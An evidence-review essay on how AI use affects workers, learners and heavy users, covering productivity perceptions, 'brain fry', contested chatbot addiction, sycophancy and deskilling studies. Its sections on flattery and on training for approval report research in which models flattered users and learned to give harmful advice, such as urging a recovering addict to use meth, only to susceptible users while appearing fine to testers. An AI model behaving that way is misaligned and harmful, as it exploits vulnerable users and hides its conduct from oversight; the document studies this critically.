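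The workers said they felt momentum while prompting, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. So how much AI seems to help can depend on when someone asks. The study is good evidence of how the strain builds up, but it covers one company and has no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the strain AI caused.

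Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, also published in Harvard Business Review. The researchers came from Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Fourteen percent of AI users said yes when asked whether they had ever had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their mental capacity. A single episode would be enough for a yes, and the question itself names AI as the cause, so the figure doesn't show how many people are regularly exhausted.

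The comparisons between workers are more useful. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people whose AI work needed a lot of supervision put in 14 percent more mental effort and had 12 percent more mental fatigue. Workers said they were more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with four or more, though people who use four tools may already have more chaotic jobs. Of those with brain fry, 34 percent intended to quit, compared with 25 percent of the others. Axios adds that using AI for routine, repetitive tasks can reduce brain fry, so it seems to come mainly from supervising the tools.

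Surveys measure tiredness better than they measure productivity, because people know when they have a headache but not how long a task would have taken without AI. Stimulants make tired people feel alert, but workers with brain fry feel foggy while they are still using the tools, which gives them a reason to stop. The strain that Ye describes is harder to notice because each burst of work feels good.

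### Where felt and measured benefit agree

Felt and measured benefit match best on short, common tasks whose results are easy to check, such as answering a customer or drafting a letter, and especially for beginners. For programming with agents, both now show a gain, but probably not of the same size. The technical workers in METR's survey thought AI made their work worth up to twice as much, while Microsoft's engineers merged 24 percent more pull requests. The two figures come from different people and measure different things, but the gap is large enough to make the higher one doubtful. Felt and measured benefit differed most clearly among experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well.

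Some of the gap comes from thinking only about the hours when AI is in use. Rogelberg cites a 2025 estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that workers were 33 percent more productive in each hour they used generative AI, but productivity across the economy rose by only 1.1 percent. A worker could correctly judge how much AI helps during those hours and still overestimate how much it helps over a whole week.

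AI users aren't the only people who overestimate benefits. Healthy people on Adderall thought it had sharpened their minds when tests showed no improvement, and economists overestimated the benefit of an AI tool that other people were using. AI might still make people worse at judging their own performance than other tools do, but there is hardly any evidence either way. METR knows of only one study that collected both estimates and experimental results from the same users, its own trial of 16 programmers. A fair test would also ask programmers how much time they save with a tool without AI, such as a faster computer, and check their answers by experiment.

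Programmers can test whether AI speeds up their own work by copying METR's method. They would list their tasks in advance, toss a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one, and record how long each takes. They would have to do about half the tasks without AI.

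## Whether use becomes compulsive

The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, doesn't list an addiction to AI. Its closest diagnosis is gaming disorder. Someone with this disorder has lost control over gaming, increasingly puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing despite the harm. The pattern must seriously disrupt the person's life and normally has to last a year. Long hours of play aren't enough for a diagnosis, and a person can have the disorder without tolerance or withdrawal.

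The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, has a longer list. It proposes nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, including tolerance, withdrawal and deceiving others about how much one plays. A person must meet at least five within a year. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out both lists and then looked for similar symptoms among chatbot users. They searched 14 Reddit forums for people describing their own addictive use and found 334 relevant posts and comments, of which 197 mentioned symptoms.

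### Applying the ICD-11 criteria

Loss of control is the best criterion for telling addiction from enthusiasm. Forty-five of the 197 entries described failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting and reinstalling a chatbot app.

Most regular users seem able to stop, at least when paid. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. People earned $80 for the longer break, according to *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026). A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. About 81 percent of the two-week group kept to the break, compared with 92 percent of the one-day group.

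That is decent evidence that ordinary use is under control, but it doesn't show that nobody is addicted. The researchers enrolled only people who agreed in advance to abstain. Payment can also help people with an addiction abstain, and some clinics reward cocaine users for clean urine tests.

The priority criterion is harder to apply to work. A programmer who spends eight hours a day with a coding agent may just be doing the job. Stannard, who gave up nearly all his leisure to keep his agents busy, came closer to meeting it, but then he decided to stop. The Reddit entries are more worrying because in 109 of them, chatbots dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour. One user had lost interest in everything except the bots.

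As for harm, 63 entries described conflict with schoolwork, relationships or other parts of life. Some of the people who wrote them could well meet all three criteria. But a Reddit post can't show whether the trouble lasted a year, and no clinician examined the writers.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the entries by type of use, classing 125 as escapist role-play and 86 as relationships with a chatbot companion. Only 13 concerned people who couldn't stop asking questions, although seeking information and advice makes up much of what people do with ChatGPT. So the clearest cases come from uses that are rare on general assistants. The posts end in April 2025, so they provide little evidence about the coding agents that programmers have stayed up at night using since then.

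### How researchers measure AI addiction

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to find out how common addiction is. They often take a list of symptoms from research on drugs, gambling, gaming or social media and rewrite each symptom as a statement about AI. People rate how strongly they agree, and the researchers add up the ratings. They then use a statistical method called factor analysis to see which answers tend to go together, but this can't show whether people with high scores are ill.

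Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, more than half of them on college or university students. One study had borrowed seven items from a scale for addiction to fast food. Another put the following statements into a single measure of AI dependence:

| Statement | What agreement might mean |
|---|---|
| "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" | Loss of control, or work that is hard to do without it |
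| "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" | Withdrawal, or the unease of someone who has left their phone at home |
| "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" | Preoccupation, or a belief that it beats a search engine |
| "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" | Emotional attachment, which isn't in itself a disorder |

A person who happily relies on ChatGPT for work could agree with the first three items and get a high score. The problem comes partly from applying items designed for one product to another. Few people need cocaine to do their jobs, so discomfort without it is a fairly good warning sign, but it is normal to feel discomfort without a useful tool, such as a pair of glasses.

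Other scales have different faults. Dagnino and colleagues found that one scale of "functional dependence" mostly measured whether people trusted the model's answers. Another includes fear of becoming obsolete and concern about performance, so someone whose boss ranks staff by AI use could score highly on it while wishing the tool didn't exist.

Even a much better questionnaire would produce many false positives if addiction is rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 users are addicted, and that the questionnaire correctly flags 9 of them but also flags 10 percent of everyone else. It would flag 108 people, 99 of whom would not be addicted. A headline that 11 percent of users are addicted would overstate the rate about tenfold.

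PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a scale that includes one of the better items for detecting compulsion, trying and failing to cut back. Researchers could follow up high scorers with clinical interviews and ask what they have lost through their use. Without those interviews, the percentages of high scorers shouldn't be compared with the share of people who try cocaine and become dependent on it, which is roughly one in five.

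### Whether AI addiction exists

The psychologists Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming “AIholic”* that researchers have repeated an old mistake by treating a popular new activity as a disease. They counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They say that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and trouble functioning. They found no such evidence for chatbots and warn that the addiction label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

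The sceptics' objection to the scales is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out addiction in a minority of users. Shen and colleagues wrote partly in reply, warning that undiagnosed problems also hurt people. The team's senior researcher, Dongwook Yoon, said more bluntly in The Brighter Side of News' *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* that AI addiction is a growing problem that "some researchers deny". The Reddit accounts describe the distress and loss of control that the sceptics wanted evidence of, though only in the users' own words.

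In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. They concluded that the studies showed neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). The review covers work only up to 2025 and isn't exhaustive. The team had lost the detailed logs of its original search and had to check the sources again.

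Attachment, in the strict sense used here, means that a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort in distress, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and suffers when separated. According to Harvard, its researcher Julian De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four signs. Part of his evidence is a study of 14 users of the companion app Replika, which is too few to tell us much about users in general. Even if he is right, attachment isn't the same as addiction, since most people are attached to their families.

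People's descriptions of themselves as "addicted" are also a poor guide to whether their use is compulsive. To Vima's *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media* describes an experiment with 824 adult Instagram users. When researchers suggested that frequent use might be an addiction, most participants readily adopted the idea, including many without symptoms. Shen and colleagues searched for posts using words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so they probably included some people who used those words without having symptoms.

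Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, a support group that follows the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous, has had an influx of chatbot users. K-News' *Некоторые пользователи чат-ботов начали обращаться к программе «12 шагов»* (2026) reports that the group holds about 100 online and 30 in-person meetings a week and has members in more than 80 countries. Those figures cover every kind of technology, and nobody has published a count of the AI users. Lenta.ru's *Зависимые от ИИ начали собираться на встречи анонимных нейроголиков* (2026) reports that a Wired reporter joined an online meeting with more than 40 people.

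These groups are good evidence that some people want to stop and find it hard. They don't show how many people have this problem, since even a thousand members would be only about one in a million AI users. They also don't show that a twelve-step program helps people who use chatbots compulsively. Abstinence could be sensible for someone who role-plays with a chatbot all night, but it makes little sense for someone whose employer requires Copilot.

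### Four weeks with a chatbot

Heavy users might be lonely because they chat so much, or they might chat because they are lonely. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomized trial with 981 adults, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so the trial doesn't settle which explanation is right, although people sometimes cite it as doing so.

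The researchers did assign how participants used ChatGPT and what they talked about. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. All nine resulting groups had to chat for at least five minutes a day, so there was no comparison group without a chatbot. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI.

Participants who chose to chat longer were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, with the clearest relationship for dependence. The researchers adjusted for initial loneliness and dependence, but someone whose month was going badly might have chatted more as a result. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused the drop.

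The assigned conditions had small effects at most. In the March 2025 version, people using voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent. However, that analysis adjusted for how long people chatted, which the assigned voice affected. Adjusting for something the treatment changes can undo part of the benefit of random assignment. Another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

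The usage records are more reassuring than the paper's reputation suggests. People averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, with little change over the four weeks. The heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes. Scores for dependence and problematic use were near the bottom of their scales early in the study. These results don't suggest that the group was losing control, although the $100 payment and set topics may have made chatting feel like an obligation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, shows that the researchers measured problematic use with a scale that Yu and colleagues had modelled on the criteria for internet gaming disorder.

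The trial in which people gave up AI is better evidence on loneliness because participants were randomly assigned to stop for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. People in the two-week group also spent more time with others, partly because they asked colleagues and relatives for help that they would otherwise have got from AI.

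The effect is small, and Dolan notes that the researchers had designed the trial to detect differences about three times as large. They also departed from their planned analysis, although the original method gave a similar estimate. If the result holds up, it suggests that AI use can harm people who aren't addicted. More than four-fifths of the participants used AI mainly for productivity, and a person can lose a little human contact each day by asking a chatbot instead of a colleague.

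### One more prompt

If some users do lose control, one feature of the product that may contribute is unpredictable reward. Psychologists have known since the mid-twentieth century that animals rewarded after a varying number of lever presses keep pressing long after the rewards stop, and slot machines pay out in much the same way.

Thomas, who likened coding agents to slot machines that celebrate losses, explains their appeal through the concept of flow. Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for full absorption in a task that suits one's skills and gives clear signs of progress. Gambling researchers use "dark flow" for similar absorption in a machine that gives misleading signs of progress, and Thomas thinks coding agents can produce it too.

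It is also hard to find a good moment to stop prompting. If each attempt has a one in four chance of working, about a third of users will fail four times in a row. Their fifth attempt is still as likely to succeed as their first, so trying again always seems as reasonable as it did before. Unlike a losing pull on a slot machine, though, a failed prompt can show the user what to change. The job also ends when the program works, although the user may immediately start another.

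Experiments support Thomas's claims about slot machines, but her claims about agents rest mostly on testimony. Her idea is testable. Rewards are most unpredictable when half of all attempts succeed, so the pull should weaken as agents become more reliable. If programmers find it harder to stop using an agent that nearly always works, usefulness explains the pull better than gambling does. The test would have to hold the tasks constant, because people give better agents harder jobs.

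### Flattery

Another possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the cost of accuracy. In a 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

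The title overstates the evidence on dependence, because being willing to use a product again doesn't mean being unable to stop. The finding matters more as evidence about companies' incentives. If users prefer flattery, a company that follows their ratings will produce more of it, including for the few users who have trouble resisting it. In the Reddit study, one person with low self-esteem described getting hooked on a "false sense of validation". Other reports link flattering models to delusions.

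### Training on approval

A model can learn to flatter only the people who respond to flattery, as Williams and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on the approval of simulated users in conversations about therapy, personal decisions, bookings and politics. Most of these users approved of good advice, but a few would approve of harmful advice if it suited them.

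The best-known example is Pedro, a fictional taxi driver recovering from methamphetamine addiction. The trained model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, told him he needed "a small hit of meth to get through the week", according to Live Science's *'Meth is what makes you able to do your job'*. The models generally gave helpful advice to users who weren't susceptible.

A small calculation shows why training can lead to this. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible. Suppose also that 80 percent of ordinary users approve of good advice and 10 percent approve of harmful advice, while 60 percent of susceptible users approve of good advice and all of them approve of harmful advice.

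| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 79.6% |
| Gives everyone harmful advice | 11.8% |
| Gives harmful advice only to susceptible users | 80.4% |

Training that rewards approval will favour the last policy if the model can tell the two groups apart. The company would see its ratings rise by less than one percentage point, and a tester posing as an ordinary user would notice nothing wrong. The researchers found that filtering out bad answers during training helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

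The users were simulated, and AI companies train on much more than approval, but there is some real-world evidence of the danger. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model excessively flattering, and later said the update had included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Critics who echo others' complaints about addictive design worry about this mechanism the least often of the three, but it best explains how a product could be harmless on average and dangerous to a few.

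### "Make people addicted"

In June 2026, Microsoft announced Scout, an assistant that can act for its user in the company's office software. 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* reports that an internal plan for the product had three phases, the first of which was "Make people addicted". In that phase, the team would build up features that make people "depend on it daily". According to the plan, this was already happening.

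Two days after the story appeared, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that addiction was "absolutely a non goal" and that he wasn't sure who had written "this nonsense". 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* points out that the document named its authors. One was Omar Shahine, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Scout. According to a note in the document, AI had helped write it and a human had verified every sentence.

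The plan is evidence that the people in charge wanted users to depend on Scout daily before they added more features, and that they were comfortable putting this in writing. It isn't evidence that Scout is addictive, because people who build apps often say "addictive" when they mean popular, and depending daily on an assistant that handles email is reliance, which may do no harm.

Microsoft says publicly that its goal "isn't more screen time. It's more time back". In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI similarly said it cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful.

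Companies can't tell from return visits whether a user is satisfied or compulsive, because both kinds of user come back. They could learn more by asking a sample of users whether they had tried and failed to cut down, and they could publish the answers. They could also make it easier to leave. Shen and colleagues found that Character.AI's page for deleting an account warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared". *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026), from the university behind the study, says that chatbot design could be partly to blame for addiction.

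### Grief for GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Some users were distraught, and within days the company gave paying customers the old model back. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

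Their distress looks a little like withdrawal, since it began when they lost access to GPT-4o. But doctors can ease heroin withdrawal with methadone, a different opioid, whereas many GPT-4o users didn't want the newer chatbot that was available the same day. That suggests grief for a particular personality more than a need for chatbots in general. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports similar reactions to personality updates among users of companion apps.

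A critic could reply that warmth had the drug-like effect and GPT-5 offered less of it. To test this, researchers could offer grieving users a new model with the same warm style but a different name and no memory of them. If their distress lifted quickly, that would support the critic's explanation.

The Reddit entries contain more plausible examples of withdrawal. Thirty-eight described bad feelings when the person couldn't use a chatbot. One user wrote that doing anything else made their chest physically hurt, and that only chatting with the AI relieved the stress.

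## What use does to skill and learning

Even people who control their AI use well may experience deskilling, which is the loss of an ability because a tool now does the work that maintained it. Visinoni compared this loss to a muscle wasting without exercise, and Raitner pointed to doctors who had become worse at colonoscopies when working without AI. Failing to learn a skill in the first place is a separate problem. Most experiments on language models test for this second problem because it is easier to follow learners for an afternoon than experts for years.

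### The Polish colonoscopies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to analyse the camera's pictures and mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others.

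The researchers looked at procedures done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of them (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI tool was introduced, and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational study compared two periods, so any other change between them could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

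Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of procedures, lower than before the tool arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have come to depend on the tool so much that its help couldn't make up for their lost skill. Or the workload, or something else about that winter, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The study's data can't show which explanation is right. Much of the fall in detection without AI also came from five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the men's went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. Rates as unusually high as the women's tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

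If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is a poor explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. A change in attention is more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to the tool become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when it is off.

People often retell the study inaccurately. Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* presents an association as a cause in its headline. An editorial in a medical journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reports that detection fell after the centres withdrew the AI, especially among less experienced doctors. But the centres never withdrew it, and all 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years. The study is also only indirect evidence about ChatGPT, because the tool wasn't a language model and only pointed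 at spots on a screen while the doctor did everything else.

### After the AI is taken away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a similar detector, while they used it, and after they no longer had it. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

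| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The experienced doctors could still have declined slightly, but probably not by as much as in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That is plausible, especially if the problem is attention, but their trial doesn't show a recovery. They didn't measure how the doctors performed without AI during the middle phase, so there may have been no loss to recover from. The experienced doctors also got no measurable help from the detector, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool they hardly use.

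A study by Okumura and colleagues, described in the editorial, is also fairly reassuring. It followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their work without AI. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The study covered a single centre, and the team included developers of the tool. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm deskilling.

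### A chatbot in maths lessons

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial with a language model, in which nearly 1,000 students in Turkish high schools were assigned to one of three groups for maths practice. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as textbooks. All the students then took an exam without AI.

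During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than students without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than students who had practiced without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as those students.

Most students with the plain chatbot simply asked it for the answer, and it was right only 51 percent of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The model was GPT-4, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths. That should reduce the harm from copying wrong answers, but it also makes copying more rewarding.

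The students didn't lose any maths that they had known before. They failed to learn some that they would otherwise have learned.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar test on 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

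The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it. Shen and Tamkin call this 17 percent, though 4.15 is about 15 percent of 27. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a bell curve, a random programmer without AI would outscore a random programmer with it about 70 percent of the time. The AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average.

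The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and may have learned by fixing them. This matters because people who supervise a coding agent need to spot its mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of nearly everyone in the AI group and sorted them by how they had used the assistant.

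| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

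The differences are large, but the groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own methods. Those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The experiment shows that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but it doesn't prove that asking about concepts would have prevented this.

The programmers seem to have had some idea of how AI affected their learning. Those without AI correctly said they had learned more, and some of those with AI wrote that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the library. This is weak evidence against Glyph's view that users can't judge what the tools do to them. Commercial interest is an unlikely explanation for the finding, since Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding agents and published its own summary of the results.

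In an early pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. This suggests that telling people to practise without AI often won't be enough. It isn't evidence of craving, because the participants were online workers who had good reason to finish quickly.

### Which uses help learning

Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in November 2026, is the broadest review of this kind of research. Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection could test cause and effect convincingly. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material or practise than when they have it produce the work, though neither use helped consistently.

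A study of 85 Brazilian business students shows the risk of having AI produce the work. Students who used ChatGPT prepared a presentation in 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for those who didn't, but they did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Spending less time on the subject might be enough to explain their lower scores. Students who wanted to save time may still consider the tradeoff worthwhile.

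Students in two other trials learned more with AI. In one, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it. Those who used AI knew more about the topic than those who used traditional resources, both straight afterwards and a week later. The other trial involved 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone. Some had ordinary maths lessons, while others used Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks, with teachers setting the goals. Gemini raised scores by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. A Google team helped run that trial. A larger trial, with almost 7,000 American middle-school pupils, found no overall improvement on a later test from adding an AI tutor to a maths program.

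Making a chatbot withhold answers isn't a reliable fix either. It seemed to work in Turkey, but in a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer with an explanation learned more than those who got encouragement and hints first. Copying an answer is very different from reading an explanation of it, even if the chatbot's reply is the same.

Students can also misjudge what helps them, much as the volunteers on Adderall did. In England, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts, some with a chatbot, some by taking notes and some with both. Those who took notes understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot, but the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

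The economist David Deming writes in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) that reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomized trials, made him more optimistic about some uses of AI. He had argued in January that AI makes it "awfully tempting to take the easy way out". Both views can be right, because trials show what AI can do when students are asked to study with it, and students doing homework alone may use it differently.

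Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of how students use chatbots when left to decide for themselves. They analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, from before and after ChatGPT's release. Students could easily paste some of its problems into a chatbot as text, but problems with graphs were harder to enter. After the release, older students spent less time on the text problems when working unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of getting the text problems right fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems. If students had been getting 70 percent right, that would mean a drop to about 64 percent.

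The study wasn't a randomized trial, but a rival explanation such as the pandemic would have to account for why students got worse at text problems relative to graph problems. The study is therefore decent evidence that many students let language models do their work and learn somewhat less as a result.

### The MIT brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere, is the study people cite most often when they say AI rots the brain. Fifty-four people wrote short essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG).

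The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, which is roughly how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another a moment later. People writing without tools had the strongest connectivity, and people using ChatGPT had the weakest. This does not show that ChatGPT harmed their brains, because one would expect weaker connectivity if they were doing less of the writing, just as leg muscles are less active in a lift than on the stairs.

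The memory result is easier to interpret. Walker and colleagues report that 83 percent of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote from the essay they had written, compared with 11 percent of the others. People seldom remember the wording of a text that somebody else composed. The result should worry a student who needs to know the material, but it doesn't show that the ChatGPT users' memory has got worse.

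The claim of lasting harm depends on a fourth session, in which nine people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and nine who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided from the start, but those people had already practised writing that way three times. Groups of nine are also too small to support firm conclusions. Kosmyna's team didn't look for injury to brain tissue or follow people for long enough to see whether the difference lasted, and they asked journalists not to use words such as "brain rot" and "damage".

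### Disuse and injury

A drug injures people by acting on their bodies, so cocaine can cause a stroke even in someone who exercises and stays mentally active. Skills, however, fade when people stop practicing them. A programmer who retires will gradually lose the skill without ever using AI, while one who uses a coding agent all day should keep most of it if they still regularly write code by hand.

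The loss is also fairly specific. A pupil who leaves algebra to a chatbot will be worse at it, but there is no particular reason to expect their French to get worse. With practice, people usually regain a neglected skill faster than they first learned it.

Some drug injuries can heal, as lost skills can, but the recovery differs. In 2001, Nora Volkow and colleagues scanned the brains of five methamphetamine users soon after they had stopped and again after at least a year without the drug. Their dopamine transporters, the pumps that stimulants interfere with, had increased by almost a fifth, though their scores on tests of memory and movement hadn't significantly improved. Their recovery began with abstinence, whereas a person who stops using AI also has to practise a skill to regain it.

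People have lost skills to useful tools before. In a 2020 study of 50 drivers, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that heavier users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satellite navigation most since the first test. The study was small, and few people would call satellite navigation a drug because of it. Many would accept being worse at finding their way because they rarely need to do it unaided.

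Calculators were better for learning than their critics expected. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved average pupils' pencil-and-paper skills in nearly every grade. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hinder basic skills.

A language model can do many more tasks than a navigation app or a calculator. Someone who hands over only directions or long division still has to plan, write and argue. Someone who hands all of these to an assistant could lose a little skill at each, and the combined loss might look much like the general decline that Visinoni fears. The trials don't test this, since each one covers a single subject for a short time.

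### People who never learn the skill

The drug comparison is strongest when applied to beginners. An expert whose skill has faded can remember working without AI and can recover the skill with practice, but a beginner who has always used AI has no earlier skill to recover and may not know what is missing. Beginners are also least able to check the assistant's answers, and because they save the most time by using it, they have the strongest reason to skip the learning.

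In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, most participants said they learned less deeply with AI than through reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because the AI had already answered. One said that "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". These are impressions, but they fit Shen and Tamkin's results and suggest that beginners may lose some teaching from colleagues as well as practice.

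A junior who takes the slower route may also look worse than one who delegates, so juniors face the same pressure as the two colleagues competing for a promotion.

Using AI doesn't always harm beginners' skills, though. The less experienced doctors in Norway were no worse after using it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with a detector later performed better colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors. One likely reason is that a trainee using a detector still has to steer the camera, search the bowel and decide what each mark means, while a chatbot can complete a whole exercise that the student hasn't read.

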